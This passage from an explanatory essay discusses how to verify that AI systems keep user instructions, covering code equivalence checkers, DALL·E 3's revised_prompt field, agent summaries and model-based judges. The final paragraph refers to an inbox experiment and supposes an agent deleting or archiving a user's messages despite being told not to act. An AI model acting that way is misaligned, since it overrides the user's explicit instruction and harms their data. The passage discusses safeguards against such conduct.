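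Two 64-bit numbers can form 2^128 pairs, too many to test, so the checker has to reason symbolically, as in translation validation. If it wrongly rejects correct code, the developer keeps the slow version and no error is introduced.

A prompt has no single correct rewrite to compare against, but a service can at least show the user what changed. With DALL·E 3, an image model from 2023, OpenAI had a language model rewrite each prompt and returned the new text in a field called `revised_prompt`. A user who asked for a cat on a chair could see, for example, that the rewriter had made the cat a tabby and added afternoon light, and could reword the request to avoid those details. Because the new text arrived with the image, the user could correct the next attempt but not prevent the first change. The field also could not show whether the image matched the rewritten prompt.

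An agent program could show its summaries in the same way before it continues, which the encrypted summaries in Codex now prevent.

### Instructions in ordinary language

The equivalence checker works because the slow function defines exactly what the fast one should do. Most instructions to an agent are less precise. Keeper's machine-learning lead reportedly wanted to keep every preference unless it reduced accuracy. A checker would have to decide how to measure accuracy, how large a drop matters, and whether to judge each preference separately. If another model makes these decisions, it may misread the instruction in the same way as the model that wrote the code.

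Models judge some questions better than others. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score how well documents had survived editing, but its scores, like those of other general-purpose measures, explained no more than 25% of the variation in the scores from their specialised programs. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 a narrower question, whether a summary still contained a particular instruction, and its answers were consistent with those of another model and a human reader.

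A developer can also turn part of an instruction into an exact rule. In the inbox experiment, the agent program could have blocked the delete tool until the user pressed an approval button. The rule would have held even if the summary had omitted the instruction. But translating an instruction into a rule can change its meaning. The user had told the agent not to act, and a rule that blocks only deletion would not stop the agent from archiving every message in the inbox if it had the tools to do so.
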